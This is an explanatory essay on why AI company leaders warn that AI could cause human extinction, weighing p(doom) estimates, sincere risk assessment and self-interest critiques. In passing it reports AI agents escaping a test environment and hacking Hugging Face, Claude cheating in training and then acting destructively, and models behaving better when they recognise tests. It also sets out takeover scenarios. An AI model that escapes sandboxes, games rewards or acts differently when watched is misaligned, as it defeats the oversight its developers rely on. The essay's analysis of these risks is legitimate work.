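# Why AI developers warn of human extinction: their motives, their reasoning and the evidence

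## Who has warned, what they said, and four explanations

The chief executives of several leading AI companies say publicly that their technology could end human life, and they keep building it. They are warning of an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, AI that does not exist yet and would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to align such a system, meaning how to make it pursue the aims its makers intend, and a superintelligence with other aims might permanently escape human control. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) also discusses the fear that people will use very powerful AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

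Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Turing was not selling AI, so his warning is less puzzling than those of executives who warn of extinction while raising money to build it. People have explained the executives' warnings in at least four ways.

### The warners

The four executives who matter most here run frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk owns and heads xAI. Senior researchers who work on the danger every day also matter. They include Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on how to oversee AI systems.

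Unlike the executives, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work at a research institute that sells no AI models. They agree with the executives that AI could kill everyone, but they want governments to stop its development. They disagree with the executives about nearly everything else that follows from the danger, including whether a careful company should try to build such AI first. Each person's reasons for warning should be examined separately, even though commentators often call them all "doomers", because evidence about Yudkowsky's habits of mind reveals very little about Altman's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, falls somewhere between the two groups because he worked at Google until 2023 and left partly to speak freely.

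On 30 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same kind of global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, whose *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories the Turing Award winners Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, executives from Microsoft and Google, the standard AI textbook's authors, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta had signed. ABC11 reported that more than 350 researchers and technology executives signed in total.

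The signatories named no probability, date or mechanism, and they did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could sign next to someone who thought it was one in two. A signature is therefore decent evidence that a person thinks the risk deserves public attention, but it doesn't show much about how large they think it is. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who signed in 2023, was still saying only that the odds are not zero (Fortune, 2026).

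### September 2026

Stronger and more specific statements came three years later, after a summer of AI security incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own models days later. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

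On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it well but had locked themselves into a race, believing that no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. He argued that the safety work at both companies could not withstand the commercial pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are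 gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call that work fake.

Coxon also claimed that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express fear in private but tone it down for the press.

Hubinger answered the post within an hour and a half, according to the time stamps reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks followed, speaking for himself and not for the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he said developers believe their technology could cause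 extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

Others joined in over the next two days. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there thought they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace terrifying but said he did not know what odds to put on literal extinction.

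Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, though its message was hardly new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, and notes that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing part in building its own successors, and said that "pacing" does not mean halting. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman said over the weekend that development should go slower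 than it otherwise could, without stopping. Anthropic had already suggested a slowdown in June and Altman had done so in July, but now three rivals had publicly backed the same proposal.

### What a p(doom) is

Hubinger's "above 10%" is a p(doom), the field's term for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and the online rationalist community, and it spread widely in 2023. There is no agreed method for making the estimate. Hinton gives a figure when interviewers ask for one, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who does this is making a wild guess from gut feeling. Hassabis says only that the probability is "non-zero" and regards precise percentages as "nonsense", according to a summary of an interview in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

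Guesses can still be useful if everyone knows what is being guessed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) borrows a test from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. The test requires a forecast to be tied to something objective and to have a deadline. Few of the well-known estimates pass. Musk gave his in an interview at an investment summit in Riyadh, which *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) covered. Amodei gave his on stage in Washington, in an exchange recorded in *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025). Paul Christiano, who used to be OpenAI's head of alignment and has been on its board since September 2026, gave no number in the statement quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

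| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None reported | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Axios |
| Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | "Doom", not further defined | None reported | Scribner |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
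| Christiano | September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | Chivers |

Only Hubinger supplied a number, an event and a date. Amodei's answer shows how the others' estimates can change meaning when people repeat them. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term and then described something vaguer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to include serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems that society runs on. Yet Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, which turns his remark about things going badly into a forecast of extinction.

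The dates also change when the warnings are repeated. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, while Coxon spoke of the end of the current decade, around 2030. Shendruk, who is criticising Hubinger's number, restates it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. This assigns the same probability to less than half the time, making the claim much more extreme than Hubinger's original. Axios, which was sympathetic, did something similar when it summed up all three Anthropic researchers as warning about "this decade".

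A person's p(doom) depends on which event counts as doom. In 2023, Christiano put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. A journalist could honestly report either as his p(doom). Hinton has also given two figures, though for what sounds like one question. His estimate is above 50% on his own reasoning, and 10–20% once he allows for the views of people who disagree with him.

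Some estimates also depend on a condition that people leave out when quoting them. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that *if* companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Someone can hold that view and still think catastrophe is unlikely, because they expect companies to fix alignment first or not to build superintelligence at all.

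For contrast, Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Regardless of how well AI systems forecast, these estimates specify an event and a date, and people can watch for the smaller losses on the same list.

People also disagree about what a number like 10% means. Inside a lab, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. The outsiders' reading seems more accurate, because someone who is deeply unsure but settles on 10% is still estimating a one-in-ten chance.

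### Four readings

Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic's advocacy gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain). These accusations reflect different explanations for the warnings. Another possible explanation is that he means what he says and has good grounds for it.

In the risk-assessment reading, the leaders warn because they have weighed arguments and evidence, some of it from models the public has not seen, and have found a real danger. Axios leaned toward this reading in September, after months of conversations with dozens of insiders who sounded increasingly frightened.

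The self-interest explanation is that executives issue warnings, or keep issuing them, because warnings bring money, influence or favourable rules. Saying a technology could end the world makes it sound powerful, and therefore worth investing in. Hubinger posted his warning weeks before a planned share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people saw his post as fear marketing.

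Other critics see the warners as an apocalyptic movement, with the beliefs and habits of groups that expect the world to end. Even quoting a p(doom) figure can count as evidence for this view, since it marks a person as a member of the group.

The final explanation, recurring prophecy, is that the warnings are the latest in a long series of predictions of doom and should be judged by how the earlier ones turned out. Shendruk writes that religions have tried to predict the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This differs from the charge that the warnings come from a movement, because a lone scientist with no followers or creed could still be repeating an old mistake.

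More than one explanation can be true of the same person. An engineer might pick up the idea that AI could cause human extinction in a close-knit community, check the arguments with some care, and then join a company whose share price benefits from the conclusion. Three of the explanations would then be partly true. The explanations may also fit some people better than others, so a single verdict on "the AI industry" will probably be wrong about somebody. Musk gave his 10–20% estimate while raising billions for xAI, so self-interest is a possible explanation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon quit before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so self-interest fits him less well.

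The hardest mixture to detect is sincere belief shaped by self-interest. Motivated reasoning means reaching, in good faith, a conclusion that serves one's interests. An executive who needs to believe that their company is the safest developer may come to believe it without lying. This bias doesn't necessarily make them more alarmed. The convenient belief for them is that the danger is large enough to make their work momentous but small enough to justify continuing it. Estimates of 10 or 25% fit that belief, though an unbiased estimate could fall in the same range.

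### Motive, reasoning and truth

Much of the argument over the warnings confuses three questions: what motivates the speaker, how well the speaker reasons, and whether the claim is true. Coxon insisted that this was no marketing stunt, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, promised readers in a post that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Both were addressing motive. If both are right, these people believe in the danger, but that doesn't show whether they have good reason to.

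The critics also shift between questions of motive, reasoning and truth. Shendruk attacks the reasoning by calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The remark that somebody benefits from the hype is about motive, and the failure of religious predictions is supposed to bear on whether the claim is true. Each point might be correct, but none establishes the others, because a frightened person can reason badly, a salesman can repeat a sound argument, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

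Harford tells a story that shows how little the motive for a claim can have to do with whether it is true. Louis XI of France planned to have his astrologer executed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. He was plainly trying to save his life, which is a good reason to ignore his prediction but no reason to think the king would live longer, or less long, than it implied.

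The number of people who repeat a warning is no better a guide to whether it is true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views do not make him more credible than Leike was with six million.

It is also hard to judge whether the warnings are true because most of them are about probabilities. If Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10%, and exactly right, there would be a 90% chance that humanity was still alive in 2036. His critics would then say he had been wrong, but survival alone wouldn't show that. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to acknowledge that the risk had been real.

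## The case that the warnings are sober risk assessment

If the leaders warn because they have weighed the danger, others should be able to follow their reasoning and check it. The argument is roughly that AI is getting more capable very quickly and now helps to build its own successors, while nobody can reliably align these systems or verify that they are aligned. A very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible harm. Preventing a harm that large is worth a great deal of effort, even if it is fairly unlikely.

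Amodei has written this argument out in several long essays, which makes his version the easiest to test.

### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to write code to writing most of it at the biggest AI firms. OpenAI said in September that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). By the company's own count, then, agents do a large share of the work, though three times the work needn't mean three times the progress, because experiments also need computing power.

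In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the first of which was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. If each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, safety researchers have less time to study each one, and he feared that progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

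Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a similar warning six days earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. He and a colleague stayed at the office, where they tried to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves and wondered how to alert people. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki now expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results.

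Internal results matter a lot to this case. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. This is a good reason to take insiders' alarm seriously, but it also means that outsiders have to take their word for it. Amodei's September plan would partly fix this by committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. By November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company had begun working with them.

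Amodei sometimes overstates the case. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if the trend continued, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpassed humans at essentially everything. A trend line doesn't justify that certainty, because people can extend the same line in several reasonable ways. Still, nothing that happened in the rest of 2026 made the prediction look silly.

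### Systems that nobody can fully check

Amodei says training a model is more like growing something than building it. Developers choose the data and the rewards, and then have to find out how the model behaves. So far they have found obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating, among other things.

In one experiment, Anthropic told its model, Claude, not to cheat, and then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and went on to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them find flaws in the environments, so Claude could cheat and still think of itself as good.

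Critics say that such experiments entrap the model by putting it in artificial situations that strongly encourage bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments. His argument seems logically sound to me, but it only establishes that hidden traps are possible. It gives little indication of how many there are or how bad their effects would be.

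Companies also test their models before release, but a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests. When the company's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. Amodei also does not expect well-behaved AI systems to restrain the bad ones, since companies use similar training methods and their systems could all fail in the same way.

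### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

To explain what a capable system could do, Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to act ten times as fast as anyone else. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it wanted to. Its citizens stand for AI systems, which have no bodies but could control existing robots or pay people to act for them.

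It is less clear why they would do so. An older argument holds that they almost inevitably would, because a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei rejects this as a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. He makes the more modest claim that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of them will be persistent and destructive, and that a powerful enough system could then threaten everyone. For example, a model might conclude that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals, or that it is playing a video game where the aim is to eliminate the other players.

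In the September essay, his second reason for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that the scale of possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

This part of the argument has the least support. Damage on that scale would be a disaster but far short of extinction, and Amodei says much more about how a model might come to want to kill people than about how it would kill all of them. He thinks nobody needs a specific story of how that would happen. This is partly right, because a beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. But the grandmaster is certainly trying to win, whereas people disagree about whether an AI system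 would be.

### The standards Amodei sets himself

Anyone soberly assessing extinction risk should explain how the harm would come about, admit what they don't know, and say what would change their mind. Amodei set himself similar standards in January. He wanted to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He thinks prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons. He also wrote that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

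He handles uncertainty well. He says that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, that some or all of the risks may never materialise, and that people who doubt them may be right. He thinks a credible risk is enough reason for Anthropic to accept significant burdens itself, but he wanted stronger evidence before governments imposed heavy burdens on people who don't believe in the danger. So in January he asked mainly for laws requiring companies to be open about their models and safety practices, though by September he favoured slowing AI development.

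Amodei does less well at saying what would change his mind. In November, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a real condition, but it depends on what Anthropic believes, and no outsider could tell when the company had met it. Pachocki's commitment has the same weakness. In Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed". A more useful commitment would name a test and the result that would make the company stop.

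Evidence of safety is also harder to get than evidence of danger. It is a bad sign if a model blackmails someone in a test, but a model that behaves perfectly may have recognised the test. Both inferences are reasonable, but together they make it hard for any behavioural test to reassure someone who is already worried. Amodei's best answer is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which could in principle show that a well-behaved model is not hiding anything. Researchers can already identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, but this is far from enough to show that the model is safe.

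Some people who are more worried than Amodei dislike his standards for another reason. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accuses him of "asymmetric bothsidesism", of trying to look like a sensible middle ground while attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. The complaint has some force, because someone can conclude by ordinary argument that catastrophe is very likely, and calling that conclusion quasi-religious doesn't refute it. Amodei does argue against inevitability, but a person can put the odds of catastrophe at 50% or 80% without thinking it inevitable.

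The sober reading fits other leaders less well. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and warned that a small misalignment multiplied across hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm. This is a clear mechanism for widespread harm, but extinction would need a further argument.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have assessed an extinction risk from their own work before. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other. If the reaction heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. By one account, the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this.

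Hans Bethe found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later assigned Emil Konopinski a fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

The calculation compared the rate at which reactions in hot air would release energy with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. If the losses were larger at every temperature, the reactions would die out. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every collision bringing two nuclei into contact caused a reaction, and that each reaction released as much energy as it plausibly could.

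Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures, and a fireball that large would lose energy through a further effect. The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and its experimental foundations were poor. By the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists knew that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth.

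The physicists didn't need a p(doom), because they knew enough physics to make the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure and still find that the world was safe. Nobody can do this for AI, because there is no equation for how often training produces dangerous aims, or how often developers notice in time. Making all the most dangerous assumptions about AI leads to a prediction of certain catastrophe, which doesn't help in deciding what to do.

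Some people have tried to model the risk. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates combined a series of conditional probabilities and got a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI. But some of the inputs were uncertain by orders of magnitude, and Bates warns that an average can mislead in such cases. Multiplying the probabilities makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result is still a guess because the inputs are guesses.

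Another difference is that whether the air could burn was a fixed fact, which the physicists only had to find out. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold back dangerous ones. A p(doom) is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave, and it will be too high if the warning persuades them to be more careful.

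### Why 1% and 10% can recommend the same thing

Rough numbers can be good enough for a decision. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth, so that a 10% risk becomes 9% and a 1% risk becomes 0.9%. Suppose also that a government will pay up to $1 million to save one life. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the sums look like this:

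| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 million | $12,500 |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 800,000 | $1.25 million |

The government should take the precaution whether the risk is 10% or 1%, so two officials whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can vote the same way. At 0.1%, the cost slightly outweighs the benefit. A higher price would change the result. If the precaution cost $50 trillion, it would cost $625,000 per life saved at 10% and $6.25 million at 1%, and the two officials would vote differently. A long halt to AI development might be that expensive, particularly if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

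The assumption that the precaution cuts the risk by a tenth is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the precaution did nothing, or made things worse, no p(doom), however high, would justify it. The example supports precautions that are fairly cheap and likely to work, but not every measure labeled AI safety.

### Whether the figures mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept much of this arithmetic. They say even a 1% risk of catastrophe would imply drastic policies, such as vastly more spending and perhaps a stop to AI development. This is why they object so strongly to the 1% estimate, which they think nobody has any basis for making.

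A forecaster can usually justify a probability with past cases or with a theory. Car insurers have records of earlier accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should happen. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". The pseudonymous blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny risk, but that this estimate would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

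A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster estimates very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. Someone who habitually rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

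Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures lack precision, and nobody could defend 10% against 7%. But a government still has to judge the risk, even if it refuses to give a figure. In the example above, a government that rejects the $1 trillion precaution is acting as though the risk were below about 0.125%, or as though the precaution wouldn't work. It may have good reasons for either view. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement when they advise governments not to restrict AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented on their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, and that policies should also turn out well if the risk is high.

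They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They prefer policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible advice, but it works best for policies with small downsides. Somebody still has to decide how high the range goes when a policy's downsides are large.

When evidence is lacking, it is better to report that along with the probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six, if the hidden sides are all blank, to four in six, if they all have stars. A single probability hides this range, which exists only because three sides haven't been seen.

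Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests splitting each expert's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three parts add up to one, and the probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who claims to know a great deal about AI might put 0.25 on catastrophe, 0.75 against it and nothing on ignorance, which gives a p(doom) of 25%. An expert who admits to knowing almost nothing might put 0.001 on catastrophe, 0.003 against it and 0.996 on ignorance, which also gives 25%.

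Catastrophe remains almost entirely plausible on the second expert's view, so that expert's ignorance is no reason for complacency. The ignorance would make research into the danger more valuable, since new evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Hubinger's "above 10%" is compatible with very different answers to those two questions.

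## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Outsiders can't check most of the leaders' estimates, so many ask what the leaders stand to gain. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock-market listing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company in September as boasting of a $30 trillion market. That is the revenue it would have if every possible customer bought its product, and it is roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) said in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were both eyeing trillion-dollar listings.

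With that much money at stake, the companies have a motive to say whatever raises their value, but it isn't obvious that extinction warnings do. Critics have suggested at least four ways the warnings could benefit the companies. Critics often don't distinguish between them, although each depends on a different audience reacting in a different way.

| How the warning pays | Who has to react | What should follow |
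|---|---|---|
| Danger proves that the product is powerful | Customers and investors | Sales or investment rise |
| Regulatory capture | Lawmakers | New rules burden rivals more than the warner |
| Distraction | The public, press and lawmakers | Pressure over present harms falls |
| The warner becomes the rescuer | The public and governments | The warner gets more say over AI |

### Danger as proof of power

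Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings are part of the companies' sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argues that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation could surely handle work emails, and that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling something extraordinary to justify their price.

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accuse some people who signed public statements about AI risk, including Musk and Altman, of using the supposed danger to attract investment, though they accept that other signatories are truly worried (quoted in Religion News Service, *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*). Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also argues that stories about rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors.

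Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's exaggerated claims about what its product can do, but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Readers come away believing that the product works as advertised. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns of a "mind-control ray" is repeating his boast.

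Vinsel was complaining about critics, but the companies that sell AI issue many of the warnings themselves. Vice applied the idea to AI doom, saying that people claim a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something.

Criti-hype is a useful idea because anyone who says AI could kill everyone is assuming it will become extremely capable, and that assumption needs its own evidence. But the charge of criti-hype applies only if the claim about capability is exaggerated. Calling Meta's advertising mind control exaggerates its power, but OpenAI's agents did hack into Hugging Face, so a critic who worries about AI hacking isn't just repeating a sales pitch.

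The evidence that talk of danger attracts customers or investors is weak. Religion News Service's article cites a Super Bowl advertisement in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, killing him in several ways. But the advertisement makes fun of the fear, which suggests that Amazon wanted to reduce it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also growing, but they found no evidence that the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the talk and the investment.

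If warning of danger helped sell AI, we would expect more of the people selling it to do so. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviewed the public statements of the biggest technology companies' leaders in late 2024 and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution, which makes it sound just as powerful without frightening people.

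Those companies were already rich, and a younger company that needs investors might gain more from dramatic warnings. But Altman and Amodei also began to sound more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, then said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. By September 2026 both men were warning of the danger again, shortly before their companies' planned listings. The timing fits the sales theory, but the summer's security incidents explain it at least as well.

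### Rules that favour the company asking for them

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark said he found the attack "perplexing" and that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

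Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) explained how the alleged strategy would work. Anthropic would use fear of AI to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. This would get rid of competition from start-ups and from open models, which anyone can download and run.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had made a similar charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors. Ng has interests of his own, because he runs AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups, and he joined Amazon's board that year. In the letter he says he supports open source but doesn't mention either role.

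People on the left worry about regulatory capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The 2025 accusation centred on California's Senate Bill 53, which requires more transparency from AI companies and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly. Amodei answered Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). The Decoder reports that in it he described his support as practical, given the lack of progress on federal rules, and said the bill covered only companies with revenue above $500 million. He had also told KQED that Anthropic didn't want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

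The bill Anthropic supported binds Anthropic and spares start-ups, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to crush them. Business groups didn't treat the bill as a favor to the industry either. A California Assembly analysis lists two as opponents and three more as opposed unless legislators amended it.

Supporting the bill wasn't much of a sacrifice, though. Legislators had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is trivial for a company that can raise $65 billion. The bill's exemption for small companies also doesn't rule out regulatory capture aimed at large rivals. Karpf argues that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing Anthropic already does, so that only its competitors would have to change. This also has an innocent explanation, because a company that thinks certain tests are important will run them and want its rivals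 to do the same.

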